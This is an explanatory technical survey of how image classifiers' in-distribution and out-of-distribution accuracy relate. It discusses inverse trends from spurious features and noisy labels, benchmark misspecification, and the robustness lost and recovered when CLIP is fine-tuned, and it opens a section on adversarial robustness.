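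The criticism also applies to some earlier studies more than others. A fixed training length can't explain Miller and colleagues' rising line for CIFAR-10, because that line included networks from every stage of training. But the trade-offs on Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv appeared with ordinary methods, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the inverse pattern.

Teney and colleagues accept that it is hard to estimate how common the pattern is. They found more examples in other researchers' results, including three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Another example is CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of small images on which classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

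### How wrong labels can reverse the line

A spurious feature isn't always enough to produce the inverse pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the pattern appeared in their experiments only when the training data also contained wrong labels and the models had fitted those labels completely.

Sanyal and colleagues first experimented with Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The networks had to tell whether a digit was less than 5, and colour was a spurious cue that partly predicted the label. The researchers corrupted a share of the training labels and trained small networks until they made no training errors, which meant learning the wrong labels too. They then tested the networks on digits with correct labels and a weaker relation between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks with higher in-distribution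 accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. When more were wrong, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

The second experiment used satellite images from around the world, in which the model had to name one of 30 kinds of object. Sanyal and colleagues arranged the training images so that the region helped to predict the object, and corrupted labels with a probability of 50%. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks of different designs and widths:

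| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker |

The networks in the last row stopped training early, were narrower or had stronger limits on their weights. All the networks had access to the same kind of regional cue, so the cue alone didn't cause the reversal. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the reversal disappears without the spurious relation, so both conditions seem necessary in these datasets.

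Their explanation involves nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the right answer. The useful features in a mislabelled photograph indicate the correct answer, so a model can fit the wrong label only by giving weight to nuisance features, such as the pattern of grain in that photograph. The effects of these small weights largely cancel out on new photographs from the same source. When the setting changes, many nuisance features may change together, so that their effects add up.

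For example, suppose a linear classifier labels a photograph "face" when its score is above zero. The classifier gives each of k nuisance features a weight of 0.1, and a new camera shifts each of these features by 0.5 on average, in the direction that lowers the score. Together, these shifts lower the score by 0.05k. If a photograph of a face originally scores 2, its score falls to 1 with 20 such features, but to −3 with 100, and the classifier misses the face.

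Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. For an example that the classifier correctly scored above zero,

chance of an error after the shift ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the sizes of the smallest and largest nuisance weights, γ is the average push against the classifier per unit of weight, C is the highest score any example has, and σ measures how much the shift varies. The result applies when the total push, at least kτγ, is larger than C. For the numbers above, with 100 nuisance features, C = 2 and σ = 1, Γ is 4.5 and the chance of an error is at least 98.9%. With 50 features, the guaranteed minimum is only 22%.

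The theorem assumes that the shift moves scores toward the wrong answer. A shift that lowers every score makes the classifier miss faces, but it also makes its correct "no face" answers less likely to become wrong. Sanyal and colleagues extend the argument to unequal classes and to mixtures of shifts that raise scores and shifts that lower them.

More training data may not improve out-of-distribution accuracy. If 5% of labels are wrong, a training set ten times larger contains ten times as many wrong labels to memorise, so the model gives weight to more nuisance features. In simulations with a linear classifier, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy, but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy when some labels were wrong.

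It is unclear how often this matters in practice. The researchers built the spurious relations into both image datasets, and a 50% chance of corrupting each label is a severe test. Stopping training before the network memorised its labels was enough to keep the relation between the two accuracies positive. Developers with many doubtful labels, such as labels collected automatically from the web, have the most reason to check for this effect.

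### Do the usual tests make spurious features harmful?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with training methods designed to avoid spurious features. The comparison used DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each contain several settings, and found that carefully run ERM performed as well as the best methods on every dataset. If models often fail in new settings because of spurious features, the methods designed to avoid them should have beaten ERM.

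Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are to blame. The pictures in the new setting differ from the training pictures, but not in a way that makes the spurious features harmful. A model that relies on them can therefore still score well. They call such a test misspecified, meaning that it doesn't measure what researchers want to measure. (Teney and colleagues use the same word for a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy.)

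They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift that reveals this reliance must either reverse the relation between the spurious feature and the answer or make the feature's signal weak enough compared with the noise.

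In the regression example, the model that used both the core and spurious features was more accurate than the core-only model until the spurious feature had lost more than half its strength. A test with a milder change would therefore rank the two models in the same order as the training setting, even though one of them relies on the spurious feature.

Colored MNIST can meet the condition because researchers control the colours. In the version in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), colour has a strong positive relation to the label in two settings and the opposite relation in a third. The standard methods had high accuracy in the first two settings but did poorly in the third. When the researchers added another setting with the opposite relation, accuracy in the worst setting came much closer to the typical accuracy.

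Real datasets rarely behave like this. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show the rising line, so they appear misspecified for this purpose. They list a few that meet their conditions and suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between a cue and the answer. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also applied the analysis to CivilComments and concluded that spurious correlations are a concern for text as well as images. They recommend favouring tests without a rising line and not averaging results over many datasets, because the average can hide the few that matter.

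This is a good reason not to treat the rising lines as proof that spurious features are harmless. But whether a test is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. If a test contains the changes that a hospital expects, and more accurate models do better on it, the hospital has learned something useful. A test without a rising line isn't necessarily a good one for this purpose either, because the line can also disappear when the models learned nothing that carries over or when they all have nearly the same ID accuracy. And if researchers keep only tests on which the trend fails, they can't use those tests to estimate how often it fails in general.

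### Searching for examples where the trend reverses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy may also rise with in-distribution (ID) accuracy across a whole test set but fall on some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program called OODSelect to search for such examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. OODSelect searches for the subset of a given size on which OOD accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps.

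Pearson's correlation, R, is 1 when the models all lie exactly on a rising line and −1 when they all lie on a falling one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any R at or below −0.3 as an inverse pattern. The rank correlation in the last column depends only on how the models rank in each setting, so a few extreme models affect it less than they affect R.

| New setting | Examples | R, all examples | Largest subset with an inverse pattern | R in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
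|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs from another collection | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
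| Camera traps, new location (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The radiographs are the most striking case. The task was to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, and R was −0.91 on a subset of 45,000 images, or 63% of the test set. For the subset of 55,000, the table gives −0.46 and a plot in the same paper gives −0.60, but both values are clearly negative. The sketches are close to the opposite extreme, because the inverse pattern covers only a few hundred of them.

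OODSelect searches for an inverse pattern, so finding one is less informative than it would be in a test set collected for another purpose. Even a large subset that shows the pattern may be weak evidence. Suppose detector A is right on 80 of 100 photographs and detector B on 70. Both are right on 65, only A on 15, only B on 5, and neither on the other 15. Without the 15 that only A gets right, B is ahead on the remaining 85, with 82% to A's 76%. Reversing the order of two models on most of a test set is therefore easy, although doing the same for hundreds of models at once is much harder.

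Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this mainly by holding out models. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples and 20% to set the program's options, then calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%. If a subset depended only on the quirks of the models used to choose it, the inverse pattern should disappear in the held-out models. In a stricter test, they chose the examples with models of one kind of design and tested them on models of another. The correlations were weaker, but the conclusion didn't change.

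This is good evidence that the pattern holds for more than a few particular models. But all the models for a dataset learned from the same training data, so they may share mistakes caused by accidents in that data. The researchers also did not hold out examples, so they show that better models do worse on these 55,000 radiographs, but not that the same would happen with radiographs from similar new patients.

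The other controls test whether a simpler way of choosing examples would give the same result. Random subsets of 5,000 radiographs had an average R of 0.86, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect's subset of the same size. The 5,000 radiographs that models most often got wrong had an R of −0.40, so difficulty explains only part of the negative correlation. It may explain more at hospital 5 of Camelyon17, where the 5,000 hardest images had an R of −0.44 and OODSelect's had −0.43. Choosing the images that looked least like the training images, as measured by CLIP, often gave positive correlations.

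Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say their conclusions are unchanged under rank correlation. That is true for most of the datasets, but the rank correlation is positive in the largest subsets for hospital 5 and for the sketches. A few extreme models probably account for much of the negative R in those two cases.

It would help to know what the selected examples have in common. "Pleural Other", a category of lung-lining conditions, was recorded for 68% of the selected radiographs and 61% of the whole test set, and patients' sex and race also differed. In the camera-trap subset, animals are often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures include centred bobcats in daylight. These differences could plausibly cause failures, but they are modest in the radiographs and don't identify the spurious feature. AI models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked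 them to describe the differences for other datasets.

The inverse pattern mostly disappeared for vision-language models, which the researchers tested without first training them on these datasets. On the selected subsets, their R ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The ID and OOD examples both came from outside the models' training setting, unless the models' training data already included these public datasets, in which case both came from inside it.

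According to the preprint's abstract, the rising line is often an artefact of mixing different kinds of examples, but in the conference proceedings the claim is only that it can be one. The evidence fits the second wording better. The line does hold across the whole test set, so the more accurate model is still the better choice if future patients resemble that set. A different model might do better if they mostly resemble the selected subset.

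### Which pattern should one expect?

Teney and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the two accuracies depends on the size of the distribution shift. With a mild shift, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, most useful features stay useful and the line rises. With a larger shift, more features become spurious, and the result may be a vertical line, a shapeless cloud or a falling line. With an extreme shift, almost nothing the models have learned remains useful. They call this ordering informal, and size alone doesn't determine the result, because a small change to a cue that models rely on heavily can do a lot of harm, while a large change to something they ignore does none.

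The relationship also depends on which models are compared. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no clear linear trend, Teney and colleagues found falling slopes among classifiers built on the same network, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a strongly rising line across 944 models. These results can all be right. A broad collection includes models that have learned the task badly and do poorly everywhere, which helps to produce a rising line. Good classifiers that share most of their layers may differ mainly in which features they use. At hospital 5, R was 0.80 but the rank correlation was only 0.48, which also suggests that the line depends heavily on the models with the highest and lowest accuracy.

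| Pattern | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The features that models use keep most of their value in the new setting, and the models differ widely in general skill |
| Vertical line | The models have nearly equal ID accuracy, but training left open which features they use |
| Falling line | The models differ mainly in how much they rely on a cue that becomes misleading or much less reliable, or in how far they have fitted wrong labels with features that then shift |
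| Rise followed by a fall | Better models first gain from features that last, and then from ones that don't |
| Flat line near zero | Almost nothing the models learned applies in the new setting |

A developer can't tell from the training data which row applies. To find out for a face detector trained on daytime photographs and used at night, the developer would need some labelled night photographs. They would also have to compare versions of the same detector as well as different detectors, because the two comparisons can give opposite results.

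## What does fine-tuning a broad model for one task cost?

Researchers can study specialisation in a single model by measuring its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on one task. This only works if the model can already do the task. Most pretrained networks can't, because they have no last layer for the new set of answers, but CLIP can. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP much more accurate on ImageNet photographs, but usually less accurate on sketches, paintings and other unusual pictures of the same objects. Several methods avoid most of this loss.

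### How CLIP classifies pictures without training on the task

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers of the same length. Pretraining on captioned pictures from the web adjusts both networks so that each picture's list is more similar to the list for its own caption than to the lists for other captions. CLIP measures similarity by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

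To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a lemon". CLIP picks the answer whose caption is most similar to the picture. If CLIP represented each picture and caption with only two numbers, a picture might be (0.8, 0.6), the lemon caption (0.6, 0.8) and the tennis-ball caption (1, 0). The similarities are 0.96 and 0.80, so the answer is "lemon". A broadly trained model used this way, without training on the task's own examples, is called a zero-shot model. The numbers for the captions serve as the weights of its last layer, and fine-tuning can start from those weights.

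For zero-shot CLIP too, ID accuracy here means accuracy on the kind of data later used for fine-tuning, usually ImageNet.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet in two ways, training either the last layer alone or every layer. They then tested it on ImageNet and five variants:

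| Test | Zero-shot | Last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
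| Average of the five variants (OOD) | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning all layers raised in-distribution accuracy by 9.6 points and lowered average out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.8 points. This supports the intervention claim much more clearly than the camera-trap experiment with CORAL does, because both changes occurred in the same model.

On ImageNet-V2, however, accuracy rose by 6.3 points. What CLIP lost there was effective robustness, its lead over standard models with the same ID accuracy. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the line for standard models as

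logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a model with 76.6% on ImageNet, the line gives 64.7% on ImageNet-V2. Zero-shot CLIP scored 70.5%, so its effective robustness was 5.8 points. For the fully fine-tuned model, the line gives 76.9% and the score was 76.8%, so its effective robustness was about zero. Someone with pictures like those in ImageNet-V2 should still prefer the fine-tuned model, because it gets more of them right.

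On the other four variants, CLIP lost both OOD accuracy and effective robustness. Its effective robustness fell by more than its OOD accuracy because standard models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to do better on these tests.

### How the advantage fades during training

Andreassen and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some were pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Others were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In both cases, effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and then faded, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness.

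On ImageNet-V2 and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the advantage had disappeared by the end of training, but a network pretrained on JFT kept some of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Changing the learning rate or training only the last layer made little difference.

The finished model is more accurate on both the ID and OOD tests than it was at the peak, so the fading is not a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

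These experiments also bear on Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP rises above the line because it gets different pictures right. Andreassen and colleagues looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet test pictures that every standard model got wrong. Zero-shot CLIP got about 8% of them right, and the best JFT network got 10%, or 237 pictures. The researchers could see no common pattern in those 237. After full fine-tuning, the JFT network's mistakes overlapped with those of standard models about as much as standard models' mistakes overlap with each other. This fits the guess, but getting different pictures right is not enough for effective robustness. CLIP with a retrained last layer still made unusual predictions, but its effective robustness was close to zero.

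Forgetting the original task does not seem to explain the loss of effective robustness. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet as fine-tuning brought it to 92% on CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, the model kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than it had without them. Fine-tuning only on the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures increased effective robustness but lowered final accuracy. None of the remedies they tried preserved effective robustness at high in-distribution accuracy.

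### Training the last layer or the whole network

Training only the last layer, also called linear probing, leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared it with training all layers, using several pretrained networks. Training all layers gave higher average in-distribution accuracy over six datasets (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average out-of-distribution accuracy over ten shifts (59.3% against 66.2%). Linear probing did better on every shift except ImageNet-V2 and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, which closely resemble the original data.

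DomainNet contributes a lot to the average OOD gap. Its task is to train on sketches and then classify photographs, clip art and paintings. Training all layers gave 55.5% OOD accuracy, compared with 79.7% for training only the last layer. Training all layers also gave lower ID accuracy, so there was no trade-off on this dataset. Without DomainNet, the average OOD gap falls from 6.9 points to 5.0.

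Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that full fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network first computes a feature and then multiplies it by a last-layer weight v:

prediction = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pretraining has already produced ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 2 would give the right answer for every input. But v starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example, perhaps because it measures something that appears only in night photographs.

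Training only the last layer raises v from 0 to 2 and makes the model correct on every input, including those with a nonzero x₂.

Training all the weights raises v and b₁ together until v · b₁ = 2. Since x₂ is always 0 in the training data, changing b₂ can't reduce the training error, so b₂ stays at 1. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The model then predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It makes no errors on inputs like the training data, but when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early wouldn't help, because v is smaller earlier in training.

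Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with more weights than the training data can determine. They show that the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above a positive minimum throughout training if the pretrained features are good enough and the new data vary in directions absent from the training data. This minimum depends on

φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|

where v₀ holds the starting last-layer weights and v* the correct ones. A random or zero start usually makes φ large.

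Full fine-tuning still gives higher ID accuracy than training only a new last layer, because real pretrained features are imperfect. Training all layers can correct those features for the task, while a new last layer can only reweight them.

Kumar and colleagues checked the theory on a dataset in which a network learns "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, for example, and then has to recognise brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of ID pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as the theory predicts, but only by about 11%, whereas in the small example one feature weight changed and the other didn't. Early stopping didn't close the accuracy gap. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate by OOD test accuracy, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and last-layer training 67.1%.

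The result also depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 96% ID and 71% OOD on the animal pictures, while training only the last layer scored 92% and 66%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) ranks the two methods in the opposite order from Kumar and colleagues' averages. Across six training domains, last-layer training had the lowest peak OOD accuracy of seven strategies, 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%. Weaker features or milder shifts could explain the disagreement, but the experiment doesn't isolate either. Freezing most of a network therefore doesn't reliably preserve OOD accuracy.

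### Training the last layer first

In the small example, if v had started at 2, the initial training error would have been zero and full fine-tuning would have changed nothing. This suggests Kumar and colleagues' remedy, LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then all the layers. It takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test | Last layer only | All layers | Last layer first, then all |
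|---|---|---|---|
| Average ID accuracy, six datasets | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Average OOD accuracy, ten shifts | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Satellite images, North America (ID) | 49.1% | 56.5% | 51.8% |
| Satellite images, Africa and Europe (OOD) | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |

LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both ID and OOD data. It also changed the features of the animal pictures far less than full fine-tuning did, by 0.0011 for ID pictures and 0.0009 for OOD pictures. On the satellite images, however, LP-FT was 4.8 points more accurate than full fine-tuning OOD but 4.7 points less accurate ID. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features were poor for that task.

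But a badly chosen last layer can't be the whole problem. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's caption weights, which already scored 76.6% on ImageNet, and full fine-tuning still reduced OOD accuracy. Training only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, also reduced OOD accuracy, by 0.8 points on average.

Spurious features offer another explanation. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of training photographs in which red admiral butterflies always sit on flowers. A pretrained model may recognise the butterfly by itself, but fine-tuning can lead it to rely on the flowers too. To discourage this, Xiao and colleagues replace part of each training picture, either the object or its surroundings, with patches from other pictures. They then train the fine-tuned model to keep its features for the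 altered picture close to the original model's. They report that this gave higher average OOD accuracy than earlier methods, and that replacing the object generally worked best.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy, WiSE-FT, needs no change to the training. It combines each weight of the original model with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one:

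new weight = (1 − α) · original weight + α · fine-tuned weight

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, α = 0.5 makes it 0.25. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the others. For the large CLIP model with all layers fine-tuned, the accuracies were:

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
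| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Best α for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

As α rises from 0, both accuracies increase at first. The OOD average peaks at 77.4% and then falls to 68.6%, while ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% and ends slightly lower. At α = 0.5, the averaged model beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and all five variants. Its lead over the better of the two ranges from 0.4 points on ImageNet-R to 3.8 on sketches.

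Averaging does much better than picking one of the two models at random for each picture, which would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the variants. But averaging doesn't preserve all of CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, the averaged model scored 79.5%, which is 1.8 points above the line, compared with 5.8 for zero-shot CLIP. It was still nine points more accurate there than zero-shot CLIP.

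The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model scores "lemon" three points above "tennis ball" for a sketch of a lemon, and the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" one point above "lemon". The average favours "lemon" by one point. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model's top answer usually had the larger lead on shifted pictures, while the fine-tuned model's did on ImageNet, so the average tends to agree with the model better suited to the picture.

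This argument no longer applies exactly when all layers are fine-tuned. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting values usually gives a useless network. Averaging seems to work here because the fine-tuned model started from the original, but Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why the averaged models stay accurate.

Averaging also makes the result depend less on training settings. Two learning rates used to fine-tune a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but OOD accuracies up to eight points apart. A developer looking only at ImageNet scores could easily choose the worse learning rate. Setting α to 0.5 worked well in most of the experiments. For the last row of the table, however, α was chosen using the test results, which a developer without OOD examples couldn't do.

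On six other shifts, including satellite images of new regions and photos from new camera traps, averaging with α = 0.5 raised OOD performance by 1.7 to 23.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. ID performance never fell by more than 0.3 points.

### Methods that work for some networks and not others

Other methods change the training itself, by penalising the model for moving too far from the original. They differ in what they hold in place. L2-SP limits changes to the weights, LDIFS limits changes to the features, and CAR-FT tries to preserve the model's ability to recognise a picture's context. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* compared these methods on three versions of CLIP, two built on vision transformers (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) and one on ResNet-50. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet and then average OOD accuracy:

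| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.3% / 49.8% | 68.3% / 59.4% | 59.8% / 43.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2% / 45.4% | 81.3% / 54.1% | 76.2% / 41.6% |
| L2-SP | 77.6% / 47.5% | 75.5% / 62.4% | 64.4% / 42.4% |
| LDIFS | 77.3% / 50.1% | 81.4% / 60.5% | 76.4% / 41.7% |
| CAR-FT | 77.6% / 48.3% | 82.7% / 59.3% | 76.6% / 43.4% |
| Function-space method | 79.0% / 52.2% | 83.3% / 63.0% | 76.9% / 46.3% |

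On ViT-B/16, L2-SP had higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than the zero-shot model, but its in-distribution (ID) accuracy was almost six points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. On ResNet-50, none of the earlier methods matched zero-shot OOD accuracy, although CAR-FT came within 0.2 points. A method that prevents the loss of OOD accuracy on one network may therefore only reduce it on another.

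The method in the last row, which the paper introduces, limits changes to the model's outputs instead. A network's weights can change a lot without affecting its answers much, and a small change to them can sometimes affect the answers a great deal. The method makes randomly altered copies of the training pictures to stand in for OOD data, and adds two penalties to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ₁ · distance from the original model's outputs + λ₂ · difference between the model's outputs for a picture and its altered copy

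Both distances are averages over the training images, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. On ViT-B/32, the second penalty alone raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, still below that of the zero-shot model. The first penalty alone restored OOD accuracy to the zero-shot level, and using both raised it to about 52%.

This is encouraging, but the main comparison leaves out WiSE-FT, so we can't tell whether the new penalties beat averaging the weights. The altered copies are also a substitute for real changes, and Baek and colleagues found that training on digital alterations didn't prepare a network for a real camera. On camera-trap pictures from new locations, the method raised ViT-B/16's macro F1 from 22.3 with ordinary fine-tuning to 39.3, but the best earlier method reached 37.2. On ResNet-50, it matched CAR-FT at about 29.

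Another approach leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small trainable network, called an adapter, that adjusts its features. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, trains several adapters with different settings and averages their outputs. If x is the original list of features and a is the adapters' average output, the new features are

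(x + r · a) / |x + r · a|

Dividing by the length keeps the list at length 1. The number r is similar to α in WiSE-FT, because r = 0 gives the original features and larger values give the adapters more influence. The adapters can be merged into one wider adapter after training, so they don't have to run separately.

Roschkowski designed the method for tasks with only 2 to 16 training images per class, where developers rarely have enough examples to tune settings. He reports that the average of the adapters is more accurate and more robust to distribution shift than any individual adapter, and less sensitive to the choice of r.

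### When the broad model is poor to begin with

Fine-tuning can't reduce OOD accuracy much if it was low to begin with. In the *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* experiments on camera-trap pictures, zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 classified only 10.6% of ID pictures and 15.2% of OOD pictures correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these figures to 69.6% and 64.1%, though other methods did even better.

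Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found the same weakness on Camelyon17's tissue slides, where zero-shot CLIP scored about 51% on a two-class task. They also tested whether LP-FT, WiSE-FT and similar methods help beyond ImageNet, using training sets of different sizes. Most of the methods significantly improved robustness on ImageNet but not on the other datasets. A method counted as an improvement only if it raised both effective robustness and OOD accuracy over a reference model.

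Only WiSE-FT with CLIP improved robustness on all three datasets at every training size. But for the tissue slides, Singh and colleagues set α = 1, which keeps only the fine-tuned weights under Wortsman and colleagues' formula, so the improvement there can't have come from averaging. Setting α = 1 makes sense when the original model does little better than guessing.

*ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tests models on out-of-distribution data after fine-tuning them for specialised tasks. According to the paper, pretraining on a larger dataset doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuned model will be robust.

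### Is the cost unavoidable?

When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way, it loses accuracy on the OOD variants, but most of that loss is avoidable. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models produces a model that beats both on all six tests, using the same training data. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model is therefore on the Pareto frontier for ID and average OOD accuracy.

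A small trade-off may remain because ImageNet accuracy and the OOD average can peak at different values of α. At α = 0.5, the large CLIP model is 0.3 points below its highest ImageNet accuracy and 0.5 points below its highest OOD average, much less than the 4.8 points lost with ordinary fine-tuning. The loss can be larger on other tasks, as with LP-FT on satellite images, and the experiments don't show whether a better method would remove it.

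Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left object detection to future work. With a face detector like PyramidBox, a developer could average the weights from before and after fine-tuning and test the result on daytime and night photographs. This would take no further training. But fine-tuning raised PyramidBox's score in the dark by 41 points, so the best α for night photographs might be close to 1.

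## Is resistance to deliberate attacks bought with accuracy?

Many papers on a "robustness-accuracy trade-off" study adversarial robustness, rather than robustness to a change of camera or hospital. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that somebody has changed slightly to cause errors. Ordinary training gives a model almost no adversarial robustness. Special training can provide a good deal, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

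### How an attack differs from a change of camera

An attacker chooses, for each photograph, the change that most harms the model's prediction, whereas a new camera alters every photograph in much the same way, whatever the model. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows all the model's parameters, and they limit only the size of the change. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value in the picture. On CIFAR-10 the usual cap is 8/255, so a value between 0 and 255 can change by at most 8. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

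Such small changes matter because a model adds up thousands of numbers. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,000 colour values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 8 mostly cancels, typically shifting the score by about 4. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all move the score the same way, shifting it by 240. A model can therefore handle grainy images well and still fail under attack.

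The two standard measures are clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test pictures, which is the same as in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In this section, robust accuracy is the share of those pictures that the model gets right whatever allowed change the attacker makes. It can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave a picture unchanged.

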